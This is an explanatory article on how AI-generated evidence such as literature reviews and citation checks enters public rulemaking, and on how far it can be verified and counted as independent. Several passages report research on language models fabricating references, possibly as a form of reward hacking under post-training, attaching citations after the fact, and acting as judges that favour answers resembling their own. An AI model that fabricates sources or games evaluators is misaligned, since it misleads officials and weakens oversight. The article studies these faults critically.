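# Use and verification of AI-generated evidence in public deliberation

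## What AI-generated evidence is and how it reaches public decisions

AI-generated evidence is a factual claim, summary, rating or check that an AI system has produced wholly or partly and that someone offers in support of a public decision. The system is usually a language model, which is trained to continue text and can write prose, references and judgements. The person offering its output may be a civil servant, a consultant, a campaigner or a private citizen. A summary becomes evidence in this sense when an official attaches it to a briefing for a minister, but not if the official just reads it and throws it away. The most familiar fault in such material is the fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy because of fabricated references, as SAnews reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of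 draft AI Policy* (2026).

Four kinds of AI-generated evidence are relevant here. A literature review gathers what published research has found on a question. One type, the systematic review, follows a published plan for finding, selecting and appraising every relevant study. Another, the rapid evidence review, takes weeks and has fewer safeguards. A citation check tests whether a cited work exists, is correctly described and supports the claim attached to it. A consistency analysis tests whether numbers, statements or documents contradict one another, for instance whether the costs in an annex add up to the total on the first page. A summary of public submissions condenses letters and consultation responses into themes, often with a count beside each.

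Reviews and summaries give decision-makers new content, while citation checks and consistency analyses assess content that someone else wrote. These assessments can be as short as "No errors found", which gives readers almost nothing to inspect.

### From a research question to a court

Suppose a US federal agency is considering a rule requiring portable heaters to have an automatic shut-off switch. (The agency's plan and the heater research described below are made up.) An official writes the research question, "Do shut-off switches prevent house fires?", and hires a consultancy to produce a rapid evidence review. A fire engineer on the agency's staff could already object that the question favors evidence of benefit and doesn't cover tenants who tape the switch down. At this point, the question can still be changed with an email.

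The consultancy's analyst then drafts the review with an AI research tool. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) sorts such tools into three classes: agents that search the open web, systems that answer from documents the user supplies, and engines that search academic literature. The choice affects what the review can contain. Academic engines find documents through citation links and digital identifiers, which field evaluations, policy notes and operational reports often lack, so the engines can miss them. The analyst is often the only person who sees the prompts, the search results and the passages the tool left out, and is therefore best placed to check the draft.

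The finished review goes to the agency. *The AQuA Book* (2025), British government guidance on assuring all forms of analytical evidence, calls the people involved the commissioner, analyst, assurer and approver. In its draft chapter *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, the commissioner accepts the analysis as fit for purpose, and the analyst carries out a first round of assurance and acts on the assurer's findings. Another draft chapter, *Delivery, communication and sign-off*, calls for the approver to provide evidence that a proper review took place, such as the notes of the board that approved the work. An assurer with only the finished report can open the papers it cites, but also needs the search terms and the tool's records to judge what the search missed.

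Publication opens the review to outsiders. Under the US procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. *REG MAP 2020* (2020), a guide on the government site Reginfo.gov, says the agency must give the public a meaningful opportunity to submit written comments and must consider all "relevant matter presented". An executive order recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments. Heater manufacturers, fire services, academics and tenants' groups can look up the references, and researchers whose papers are cited may object to how the review uses their work. *IIB014 Rulemaking*, an information sheet from ACUS, a federal body that advises on procedure, notes that agencies can also hold public meetings before the formal proposal. Such a meeting would let critics examine the review while it is still easy to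 change.

AI may be used again during the comment period. A trade association can use a language model to write its submission, and the agency can use one to sort and summarise thousands of submissions. Public criticism of the review then reaches officials through another AI output. If one engineer points out that a cited paper contains no data on fires, and the letter appears in the summary under "concerns about evidence", the officials who decide may never see the point.

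When the agency issues its final rule, it must respond to comments and state the rule's legal basis and purpose, according to the Office of the Federal Register. Officials who write those responses have another chance to open the disputed paper. Affected companies often then challenge final rules in court, which Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, a law-school text, treats as a normal part of the process. Judges work mainly from the agency's record and the parties' arguments, so they are also likely to miss a bad reference that no party has noticed.

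At every stage, then, somebody could check the review. Each of them can also assume that somebody earlier did.

### How a language model writes a reference

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far, and the software selects one of the more likely ones. The model produces a reference the same way, with a likely surname, a likely year and title words that suit the topic. Unless the model is connected to a catalogue or a search engine, no step checks the reference against a list of real works.

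Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing research. When asked for papers on a customer-analysis technique, the model GPT-4.1 produced a correctly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. Some surnames, the opening of the title and the journal name each appear in different genuine publications, and the rest was fictitious. Niimi also checked 100 computer-science references from the same model by hand. The model reproduced references to the most heavily cited works nearly word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal names and volume numbers, and publication years were unreliable throughout. The check covered one model and one discipline, but the results fit the usual pattern of a bad reference, which has enough true parts to look familiar to a specialist.

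Why the model fills a gap when it could leave a blank is a separate matter, on which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a statistical account. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and prove a lower bound for a model fresh from its first training on a large body of text:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − calibration error

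The second term is small when a question has few right answers and many wrong ones. The calibration error is small when the model's probabilities match actual frequencies, which the first stage of training encourages. So where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will write false ones. Telling them apart is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, and their example is birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. The page numbers of a little-read report seem to be the same kind of fact, since a model cannot infer them from the report's topic or its author's name.

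Despite the bound, a system could avoid invention by answering only from a fixed list of known facts and otherwise returning "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If the test instead took away nine points for each error, the same guess would average 0.3 − (0.7 × 9) = −6 points, and "I don't know" would score better.

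Asking a model for sources can also affect whether it fabricates them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) put questions to ten commercial models with and without asking for references, and found no formal references in the answers when none were requested. This is limited evidence, because an answer with no references cannot contain false ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) provides a more informative comparison between models with and without post-training, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models, with no comparable rise across the models without it. One possible reason is that evaluators who don't open the citations can't tell fabricated ones from real ones, so post-training rewards both. Naboulsi regards this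 as unproven, since models could produce the same pattern by simply obeying the instruction to give sources.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches for documents related to the question and places passages from them in the model's input. The model then writes its answer with markers that point to those passages. Larger "deep research" tools divide the work among several components. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describe one in which a planner writes a plan, researchers write short notes, and a writer composes the report from the notes and a registry of web addresses. Each note numbers its own sources, so source 3 in one note is a different document from source 3 in another. The guidelines warn annotators not to mix them up, and a component that merges the notes can make the same mistake.

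Searching makes a model less likely to cite works that don't exist, but other problems remain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that a deployed system may generate a web address from patterns in its training without visiting the page. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes that a model connected to a bibliographic database may still change an author or title when copying a record. Scoring systems that reward guesses also continue to do so when a search finds nothing useful.

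The hardest fault to see is a real source cited for a claim it does not support. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe how this can happen when a model writes its answer first and then cites whichever passage looks close enough. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, swapped internal signals between the two runs, and measured how much each swap changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket. A name that appeared in both the question and the document (Uganda, in their example) strongly affected this tendency, but the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The experiment used short questions with one-fact answers, and larger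 models may work differently. Still, matching names is a poor test of whether a passage supports a claim, because the passage can contain every name in the claim and report something else.

van Dort and Heuss separate correctness, meaning that the source supports the claim, from faithfulness, meaning that the model actually used the source to produce it. A reader can test correctness by opening the document. Faithfulness leaves no trace in the text. For a public decision correctness is what counts, though an unfaithful citation that happens to be correct is no sign that the next one will be.

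### Five levels of verification

A reader can ask five questions about any cited claim. The imaginary heater review contains this sentence: "Automatic shut-off switches cut fires from portable heaters by 40 per cent (Marlow and Teague, 2019)." The claim, the authors and the article are made up. In the story, the article reports that in 60 rented flats, heaters with a switch ran unattended for 40 per cent fewer hours.

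| Level | Question | Result for the made-up claim |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the source exist? | Yes. The journal's website has the article. |
| Description | Is it correctly described? | Yes. Authors, year, title and journal all match. |
| Support | Does it support the claim? | No. The article has no figures on fires. |
| Contrary evidence | Is contrary evidence missing? | Yes. A later survey found many switches taped down. |
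| Strength | How strong is the source? | Weak. The study was small and had no comparison group. |

The claim passes the existence and description checks, and an assistant with a library catalogue would mark it as sound within a minute or two. It fails the support check because the article's figure of 40 per cent is for unattended hours, not fires. A hurried reader could miss the error because the heaters, the switches and the figure are all in the article, and fewer unattended hours may well mean fewer fires. An honest version of the sentence would report the unattended hours, and would support the proposed rule less strongly.

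A check cannot always establish whether a cited source exists. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorts references into existing, unresolved and fabricated, so a genuine council report that no catalogue lists can be classed as unresolved rather than fabricated. Automatic tools also may not test the same things as the five questions. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies three increasingly difficult tests: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the specific facts. The heater article would pass the first two. Anyone who receives a "citation check" should therefore ask what it tested.

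The effort of checking also rises steeply. Confirming that a source supports a claim means reading the source. Finding missing contrary evidence takes a new search, because it will not be in the reference list. Judging how strong the evidence is requires someone who knows the field's methods.

### Draft, source and authority

How much checking an output needs depends on what people do with it. When the consultant's analyst uses it as a draft, opens each paper and rewrites what is wrong, an error makes some extra work for the analyst. The RAISE guidance on AI in evidence synthesis is meant for this kind of supervised use. The supervision depends on how carefully the analyst reads the papers, and correcting only the draft's grammar would leave the heater claim unchecked.

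An agency uses the output as a source when its notice cites "an AI-assisted review of the literature" as the ground for a statement about fires. The review contains no original research on heaters, so any support for the statement must come from the papers it summarizes. Readers need to be able to trace the statement to those papers, preferably to the page. AVA, the World Bank tool that Karnatak and colleagues describe, links its statements to pages in the bank's own reports so that readers can do this. If the agency cites the review but leaves out its references, outsiders can no longer check whether the papers support the claim.

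An AI output becomes an authority when people use it to settle a dispute. Suppose a manufacturer says the Marlow and Teague article has no data on fires, and an official replies that an AI citation check passed the reference. The article is still available, and someone could settle the question by reading it, but the official cites the check's verdict instead. Anyone who relies on a check this way needs to know how often the tool is wrong on such questions, and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the review.

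People can put AI-generated text to new uses without changing its wording. For example, an analyst's rough summary might go into a briefing and then into a notice, which someone quotes at a hearing as the settled finding. Unless the text is accompanied at each step by a note of what has and has not been checked, the people at the hearing cannot tell that it began as a draft.

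## When an automated output counts as independent evidence

Evidence is independent when its errors do not depend on the errors of the evidence it backs up. Suppose the agency in the heater example receives the manufacturer's objection and, before replying, runs the disputed claim through a second AI system, which also returns "supported". If the figure of 40 per cent misleads both systems for the same reason, the second result adds almost nothing to the first.

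### What a second result adds

The likelihood ratio measures how far a result should move someone's belief. It is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then says:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose the official initially thinks the claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 1. The first AI review returns "supported" for 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, so the likelihood ratio for that result is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. If the review returns "supported", the odds become 4.5 to 1 and the official's belief should rise to 82 per cent. An official who started at 10 per cent should move only to 33 per cent on the same result.

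A second, independent system of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, to about 20 to 1, and belief reaches 95 per cent. This assumes that the second system passes 20 per cent of false claims whether or not the first has passed them. If instead, among claims the first system has marked "supported", the second passes 95 per cent of the true ones and 80 per cent of the false ones, its likelihood ratio is only 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19, and belief reaches 84 per cent. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones.

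| Checks that a claim has passed | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of passing claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 900 | 200 | 82% |
| Two independent systems | 810 | 40 | 95% |
| Two systems that share errors | 855 | 160 | 84% |

To find the problem in the last row, the agency has to run both systems on claims whose answers it already knows and count how many of the first system's mistakes the second repeats. Separate accuracy scores would not reveal the problem, because the second system could be as accurate as the first when tested alone.

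Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this situation. If the error-sharing system returns "not supported" after the first system has passed the claim, belief in the claim should drop from 82 to 53 per cent, whereas agreement would raise it by only two points. Officials will usually learn more from a second system if they use it to look for objections rather than confirmation.

### Majority votes

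The classic argument for adding more systems is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If members are right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 per cent. If members are right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. Some public-sector tools take majority votes among models, including one at the UK Department for Transport.

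The theorem fails when errors are correlated, meaning that the voters tend to be wrong on the same items. Suppose a large panel of AI systems decides by majority vote, and each system is right 70 per cent of the time. One question in five contains a trap that leads them all to the same wrong answer, such as a famous paper whose abstract misstates the results in its tables. On the other questions, each system is right 87.5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. A big enough panel will get nearly all of those right and every trapped question wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80 per cent. Because the panel is unanimous on the trapped questions, a reader who treats a large majority as a sign of reliability will be most confident in those wrong answers.

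For numerical judgements, such as ratings out of ten, a short formula gives the size of the loss. If each rating has error variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n ratings has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent ratings would give σ²/n. Comparing the two gives the effective number of opinions:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten systems with r = 0.6 count as 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6 independent opinions. Adding more systems barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.7 here. Ten systems with r = 0.1 would count as 5.3. The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes, but it suggests that an agency should spend money on finding a different kind of check before buying more of the same kind.

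### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. It compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, since two good models will often agree just by being right. On the first leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the pairs agreed about 60 per cent of the time. On the second, where most questions had nine wrong options, the pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

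Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options tempt people and models alike. Part of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from anything the models share. This matters for explaining the overlap, but much less for someone relying on a second model as a check, who loses the benefit of the check whatever the cause.

Choosing a different supplier gives limited protection against shared errors. On the smaller leaderboard, other things equal, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. A one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy went with a larger increase in agreement, of 5 to 6 points. On the larger leaderboard, the same-company difference was nearly 7 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions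 that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

The 60 per cent figure can't go into the formula for effective opinions because it is a rate of agreement, not a correlation. A third test in the same paper does provide a correlation. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared those ratings with their own hand labels. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Ten such raters would count as roughly 1.5 independent opinions. That number is probably somewhat too low, because fit for a job is partly a matter of opinion, and a mistake in one human label shows up as an error in every model at once, which raises the correlation.

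Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the question with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The measure subtracts such expected agreement from the agreement observed and divides by the most that was possible beyond chance:

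similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of hard questions, comparing each model with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

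The researchers also had nine models judge free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent correct against 41). Kim and colleagues found a related pattern in their leaderboard data, where a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same one.

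An AI citation check that relies on the model's own knowledge has this weakness. A checker that opens the cited paper can compare the claim with the text, although it may misread the paper the same way the first system did. Neither study tested literature reviews, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Many newer systems search before they answer, which could reduce the overlap in their mistakes if they find different documents. But more capable models shared more mistakes, which is a reason to measure newer models' independence before relying on it.

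### Goldman's guru and Coady's weather forecasters

Philosophers had worked on the same problem with human experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the larger group. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is therefore exactly as accurate as the guru, but a thousand followers who agree with him give an outsider no more reason to accept his view than he gives alone.

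Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show why. Let X be the guru, Y a follower and H the claim. Once X's opinion is known, Y's agreement adds support only if:

P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false)

For a blind follower, both sides equal 1. A follower who adopts only 40 per cent of the guru's beliefs also adds no evidence if he is as likely to adopt a false one as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second AI system in the worked example narrowly avoids this label because its two rates, 95 and 80 per cent, differ.

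Y can meet the condition by reaching the belief separately, as a second eyewitness or a scientist with a separate experiment does, or by testing X's reasons against objections that X never considered. In the heater case, a second system could reach the belief separately by finding fire-service records, or test the first system's reasons by opening the Marlow and Teague article and looking for data on fires. Pasting the finished review into another model and asking whether it seems sound may do neither.

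Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Coady's best example, which Alves and Posselt describe in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, concerns people who simply repeat a meteorologist's forecast. They may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. If they are, their agreement is evidence that the meteorologist they repeat is worth trusting.

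Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or poor (right 50 per cent of the time), and predicts a cold day when cold and mild days are equally likely. An outsider should give the forecast a 70 per cent chance of being right. A neighbour who knows nothing about weather then repeats it. If she repeats good forecasters 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 30 per cent of the time, the chance that this forecaster is good rises to 75 per cent, and the chance of a cold day rises to 80 per cent. If she is equally likely to repeat good and poor forecasters, the chance of a cold day stays at 70 per cent.

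I expect Goldman could accept this result, because from the outsider's position the selective neighbour meets his condition: she is less likely to repeat a false forecast than a true one. The remaining dispute is over how often real followers are selective. A language model may reproduce a claim because it appeared often in the training text, and claims can become common without being well tested. A search tool selects its sources, but if it ranks them by citations, it selects partly for fame. Anyone using Coady's defence for an AI system would have to show that the system drops unreliable sources more often than reliable ones.

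In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes that two people's shared opinion should count once if an observer could have predicted with certainty that they would agree, even if neither copied the other. In his example, one woman tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from the way chickens strut. Both methods are 90 per cent reliable and nobody misapplies them. If she judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an observer should put the chances at about even, because the disagreement is between two equally reliable methods. A hundred consultancies that put the same question to the same model are in much the same position as the millions.

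### Coherence and truth

When the conditions hold, agreement can be strong evidence even among weak sources. Suppose a heater fire has ten equally likely causes, and each investigator has only a 30 per cent chance of naming the right one, with errors spread evenly over the other nine. The probability that the named cause is right is 30 per cent after one report, 62 per cent if a second, independent investigator names the same cause, and 86 per cent if a third does too. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this point about unreliable witnesses in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). Independent people who are mistaken or lying could tell many different stories, so they are unlikely to tell the same one.

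Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), stresses that the argument needs each report to have some credibility of its own and the reports to be independent given the truth. If the investigators pick causes at random, three matching reports leave belief at the original 10 per cent. If two of them copy the first, belief stays at the 30 per cent reached after the first report. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), study witnesses whose reliability is itself uncertain. Agreement between independent witnesses then also raises confidence in the witnesses, and raises it more when what they agree on was improbable beforehand. Both books contain proofs that no measure of coherence (roughly, how well a set of statements fits together) can guarantee that a more coherent set is more probable, other things being equal.

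The summary of an AI-written review usually matches its sections, and its figures recur without contradiction. Because a single process produced the whole review, this consistency isn't independent confirmation. A consistency analysis can expose an error when the parts conflict. If it finds no conflict, the review may still contain errors that are consistent with one another, as in an invented budget that adds up. When two reviews share an odd detail, such as the same wrong page number, the match is better evidence of a common source than of accuracy.

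### Testimony or instrument reading

People sometimes treat AI outputs as an adviser's word and sometimes as readings from a device. What users need to do depends on which view they take.

Goldman attributes to Tyler Burge the view that a person may accept what someone presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Goldman leaves that principle open but insists that facts about the speaker can strengthen or destroy the listener's right to accept a claim. He imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The descriptions seem acceptable until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The equivalent for an AI output would be discovering that the tool never opened a source that its output lists as checked. Anyone who treats an output as testimony should therefore find out what the system had access to, how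 well it has done on similar questions, and whether anyone behind it has an interest in the answer.

Someone can rely on an instrument without assuming it is sincere, but they need to know that it has been calibrated against known cases, that the present case falls within the range of those cases, and that nobody has altered it since. The 90 and 20 per cent in the worked example are calibration figures of this kind. Without them, the likelihood ratio of "supported" is unknown, and the official cannot tell whether to raise their belief by thirty points or by two. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating error rates against known answers for each pairing of a judge with a model it judges.

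Language models differ from both human witnesses and instruments such as thermometers. A witness can explain what she saw and bear the consequences of a false statement, while a model asked for its reasons generates more text, which need not describe how it reached its first answer. Unlike a thermometer's reading, a model's answer can change when someone rewords the request, and its developer can replace the model overnight. Calibrating a model on medical abstracts reveals little about its accuracy on council reports, and a new version may need a new calibration.

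The instrument view seems the safer default for public decisions, because it requires knowing a tool's error rates before trusting it. The agency would record the tool, its version, the prompt, the date and the tool's results on similar claims. A named official who has opened the sources would then state what the evidence shows and answer questions about it. Her statement is testimony, but it is only partly independent of the tool if she saw its answer first, since people tend to anchor on such answers.

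### The argument from impartiality

Some people present a machine's conclusions as more neutral than a human expert's because a machine has no salary, career or party. A climate paper published in the journal *Science of Climate Change* in March 2025 is a useful test of this claim. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025) lists Grok 3 beta, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as first author, followed by four people. According to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*, the paper denies that humans are responsible for climate change, and a blog post promoting it drew more than a million views. Supporters advertised it as the first peer-reviewed climate paper led by an AI.

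In the Bangkok Post's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, the news agency AFP reported that scientists disputed the paper's references and that researchers in computing and ethics warned against claiming that AI authors are neutral. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* contrasted the paper with the UN climate panel's assessments that human activities have unequivocally caused warming. The authors rejected the criticism in Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*, a statement on a partisan website that calls AFP's article a "baseless, politically motivated attack" and demands a retraction and an apology. The statement presents Grok 3 beta, the system whose neutrality was in question, as one of the parties making the demand.

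The argument from impartiality is partly right, because Goldman lists interests and biases among the things a layperson should weigh, and a model has no fee to earn from its answer. But people choose the question, the documents and the wording of the prompt, and they decide whether to publish the result, so even an impartial tool can produce a biased record. Suppose a team wants a "supported" verdict, runs the earlier AI review up to ten times and keeps the first favourable result. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one "supported" is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, for a false claim and almost 100 per cent for a true one. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.1, so a reader who starts out 50 per cent confident in the claim should end at 53 per cent.

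Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Grok 3 paper was produced that way. But a reader who sees only the finished paper can't rule it out, and listing an AI as an author doesn't help. The paper does refer readers to a statement of what Grok and the human authors each contributed. This is the right kind of information, but a full log of prompts and discarded drafts would be more useful. An AI author is also no reason to reject the argument. Whether the paper's treatment of climate models and temperature records holds up depends on the records and the studies it cites.

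### How repeated citation creates authority

A reader who traces every claim to a source can still mistake one piece of evidence for many. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped every English-language paper in the medical index PubMed that discussed the claim that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He found 242 papers and 675 citations, which formed more than 220,000 chains of citations supporting the claim.

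Only four experimental papers supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers contained results that weakened or contradicted it. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94 per cent went to the four supportive ones. Authors mostly left out the critical results, though nobody had published a refutation of them.

Review articles also did much to spread the claim. Greenberg uses the term "amplification" for the spread of a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it, and 95 per cent of the citation chains ran through four reviews by the same research group. Some citations also overstated their sources. Three papers cited one study as confirming the claim, although it had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of its five patients. A suggestion that the protein "may represent early changes" was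 later cited as proof that it came first. The same distortions appeared in successful applications for public research funding.

To test whether the missing citations mattered, Greenberg built a simulated network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical papers available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities. He chose the claim himself and classified the citations largely by his own reading, with a colleague checking 17 per cent of the papers, so we cannot infer from his study how common the problem is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar case, heavy mutual citation among 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel-cancer growths from the lungs, in which an article questioning the operation received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces figures on food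 and water through thousands of documents and looks for citation chains that end in a paper that gives no source for the figure or does not contain it.

AI reviews can both draw on such chains and extend them. A model drafting a review is likely to reproduce the works that appeared most often in its training data, as GPT-4.1 did with heavily cited papers in Niimi's test. If models also tend to cite famous papers, neglected contrary results will stay neglected. Once the review is published, other tools can retrieve it.

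In the heater example, the consultancy publishes its review online with the mistaken claim about fires. The agency's notice repeats the claim, and a trade magazine reports the notice. A year later, another official asks a research tool about shut-off switches, and the tool returns all three documents. If she treats each as an independent result with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, she multiplies the odds by 91 and raises the probability from 50 to 99 per cent. But all three rest on the same article, which covers unattended hours in 60 flats and has no figures on fires. Later tools can then retrieve the new review, which cites all three documents as sources.

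The papers in Greenberg's study all predate modern language models, so this loop is inferred from how citation and retrieval work rather than observed in his study. A reviewer can interrupt it fairly easily by following each claim back to the study that collected the data, counting studies instead of documents, and leaving out any review that adds no new data. Labeling AI-written reviews would help later readers find them, provided the label stays with the claim when someone copies it.

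## Tests of AI-assisted literature reviews

A literature review has six steps: setting the question, searching for studies, selecting the relevant ones, extracting their data, appraising their quality and combining the results. AI tools now do some of the work at every step, and each step can introduce different errors. Most tests cover only some of the steps, so a high score does not always mean the finished review is sound.

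### Where errors enter a review

AI can help define a review's question by turning a general request into written criteria for which studies count. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a system in which researchers explain their criteria in conversation and a component called the Prompt Agent converts them into instructions for the review. In the made-up heater review, instructions to look for "studies of fires prevented" would leave out the survey of tenants who tape the switch down, even if every later step worked perfectly.

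A model can help search for papers by suggesting keywords, writing database queries or ranking papers by how close their meaning is to the question. The main risk is missing a relevant paper, because reviewers can discard irrelevant papers but can't tell from the results which relevant ones are missing.

Selection usually has two rounds. Reviewers screen titles and abstracts, then read the full text of whatever remains. Two measures describe how well a person or a tool does this:

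recall = relevant studies kept ÷ all relevant studies

precision = relevant studies kept ÷ all studies kept

Low precision costs reviewers time, while low recall makes the review incomplete. Medical papers often call recall "sensitivity".

Data extraction means copying sample sizes, results and other details into a table. A model may take a figure from the wrong row, leave a cell empty or misinterpret what the figure measures. If it puts the heater article's 40 per cent in a column headed "fires", the mistake about unattended hours enters the review at this stage. In appraisal, reviewers judge how far weaknesses in a study's design could have distorted its result. A tool given only the abstract may miss the fact that a study had no comparison group. Synthesis combines the studies, either statistically (a meta-analysis) or in prose. A model can count two papers about one experiment as two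 findings, or omit a qualification without which a finding is untrue.

Developers have automated some of these steps more than others. *meta-pipe* (2026) compares six review systems, including the one it introduces. All six use AI to screen titles and abstracts and to extract at least some data. Three use it for full-text screening, three for the search strategy and only two for appraisal. Some newer systems retrieve documents and are intended to assist with the whole review, but *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes these as early-stage, with limited testing.

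A review can miss many relevant studies even when each step scores well on its own, because losses compound from one step to the next. If a search finds 90 per cent of the relevant studies, abstract screening keeps 90 per cent of those and full-text screening keeps 90 per cent of those that remain, the review contains only 73 per cent of the relevant studies.

### Two researchers with the same brief

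In early 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, worked with two UK government departments to compare two whole reviews (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*). Two junior researchers, who had both been at BIT for about two years, separately reviewed evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They received the same written brief, search terms, criteria for including studies and report template.

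One researcher searched Google and Google Scholar and read the papers unaided. The other found papers with the free versions of Elicit and Consensus, two academic search tools. This second researcher then used Claude 2 to screen and summarise the papers, and both Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help with the synthesis. Both researchers recorded their hours.

| Phase | Human only (hours) | AI-assisted (hours) | Difference |
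|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 23 | 16 | −30% |
| Selection | 10 | 14 | +40% |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 | −56% |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | −43% |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | +48% |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −23% |

The AI-assisted review reached a first draft in 36 fewer hours than the human one. The government partners thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker, and the extra revision took up almost nine of the hours saved. Selecting papers also took longer with AI, because the human researcher had already opened many of them while scanning and could choose quickly, whereas the AI tools' summaries had made opening the papers less necessary. The AI-assisted total includes four hours spent choosing tools, which a second project might not need.

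The human review cited 20 studies and the AI-assisted review cited 22. Four studies appeared in both, about 11 per cent of the 38 different studies cited. Egan and colleagues judged both lists credible because they drew on reputable sources and well-known researchers.

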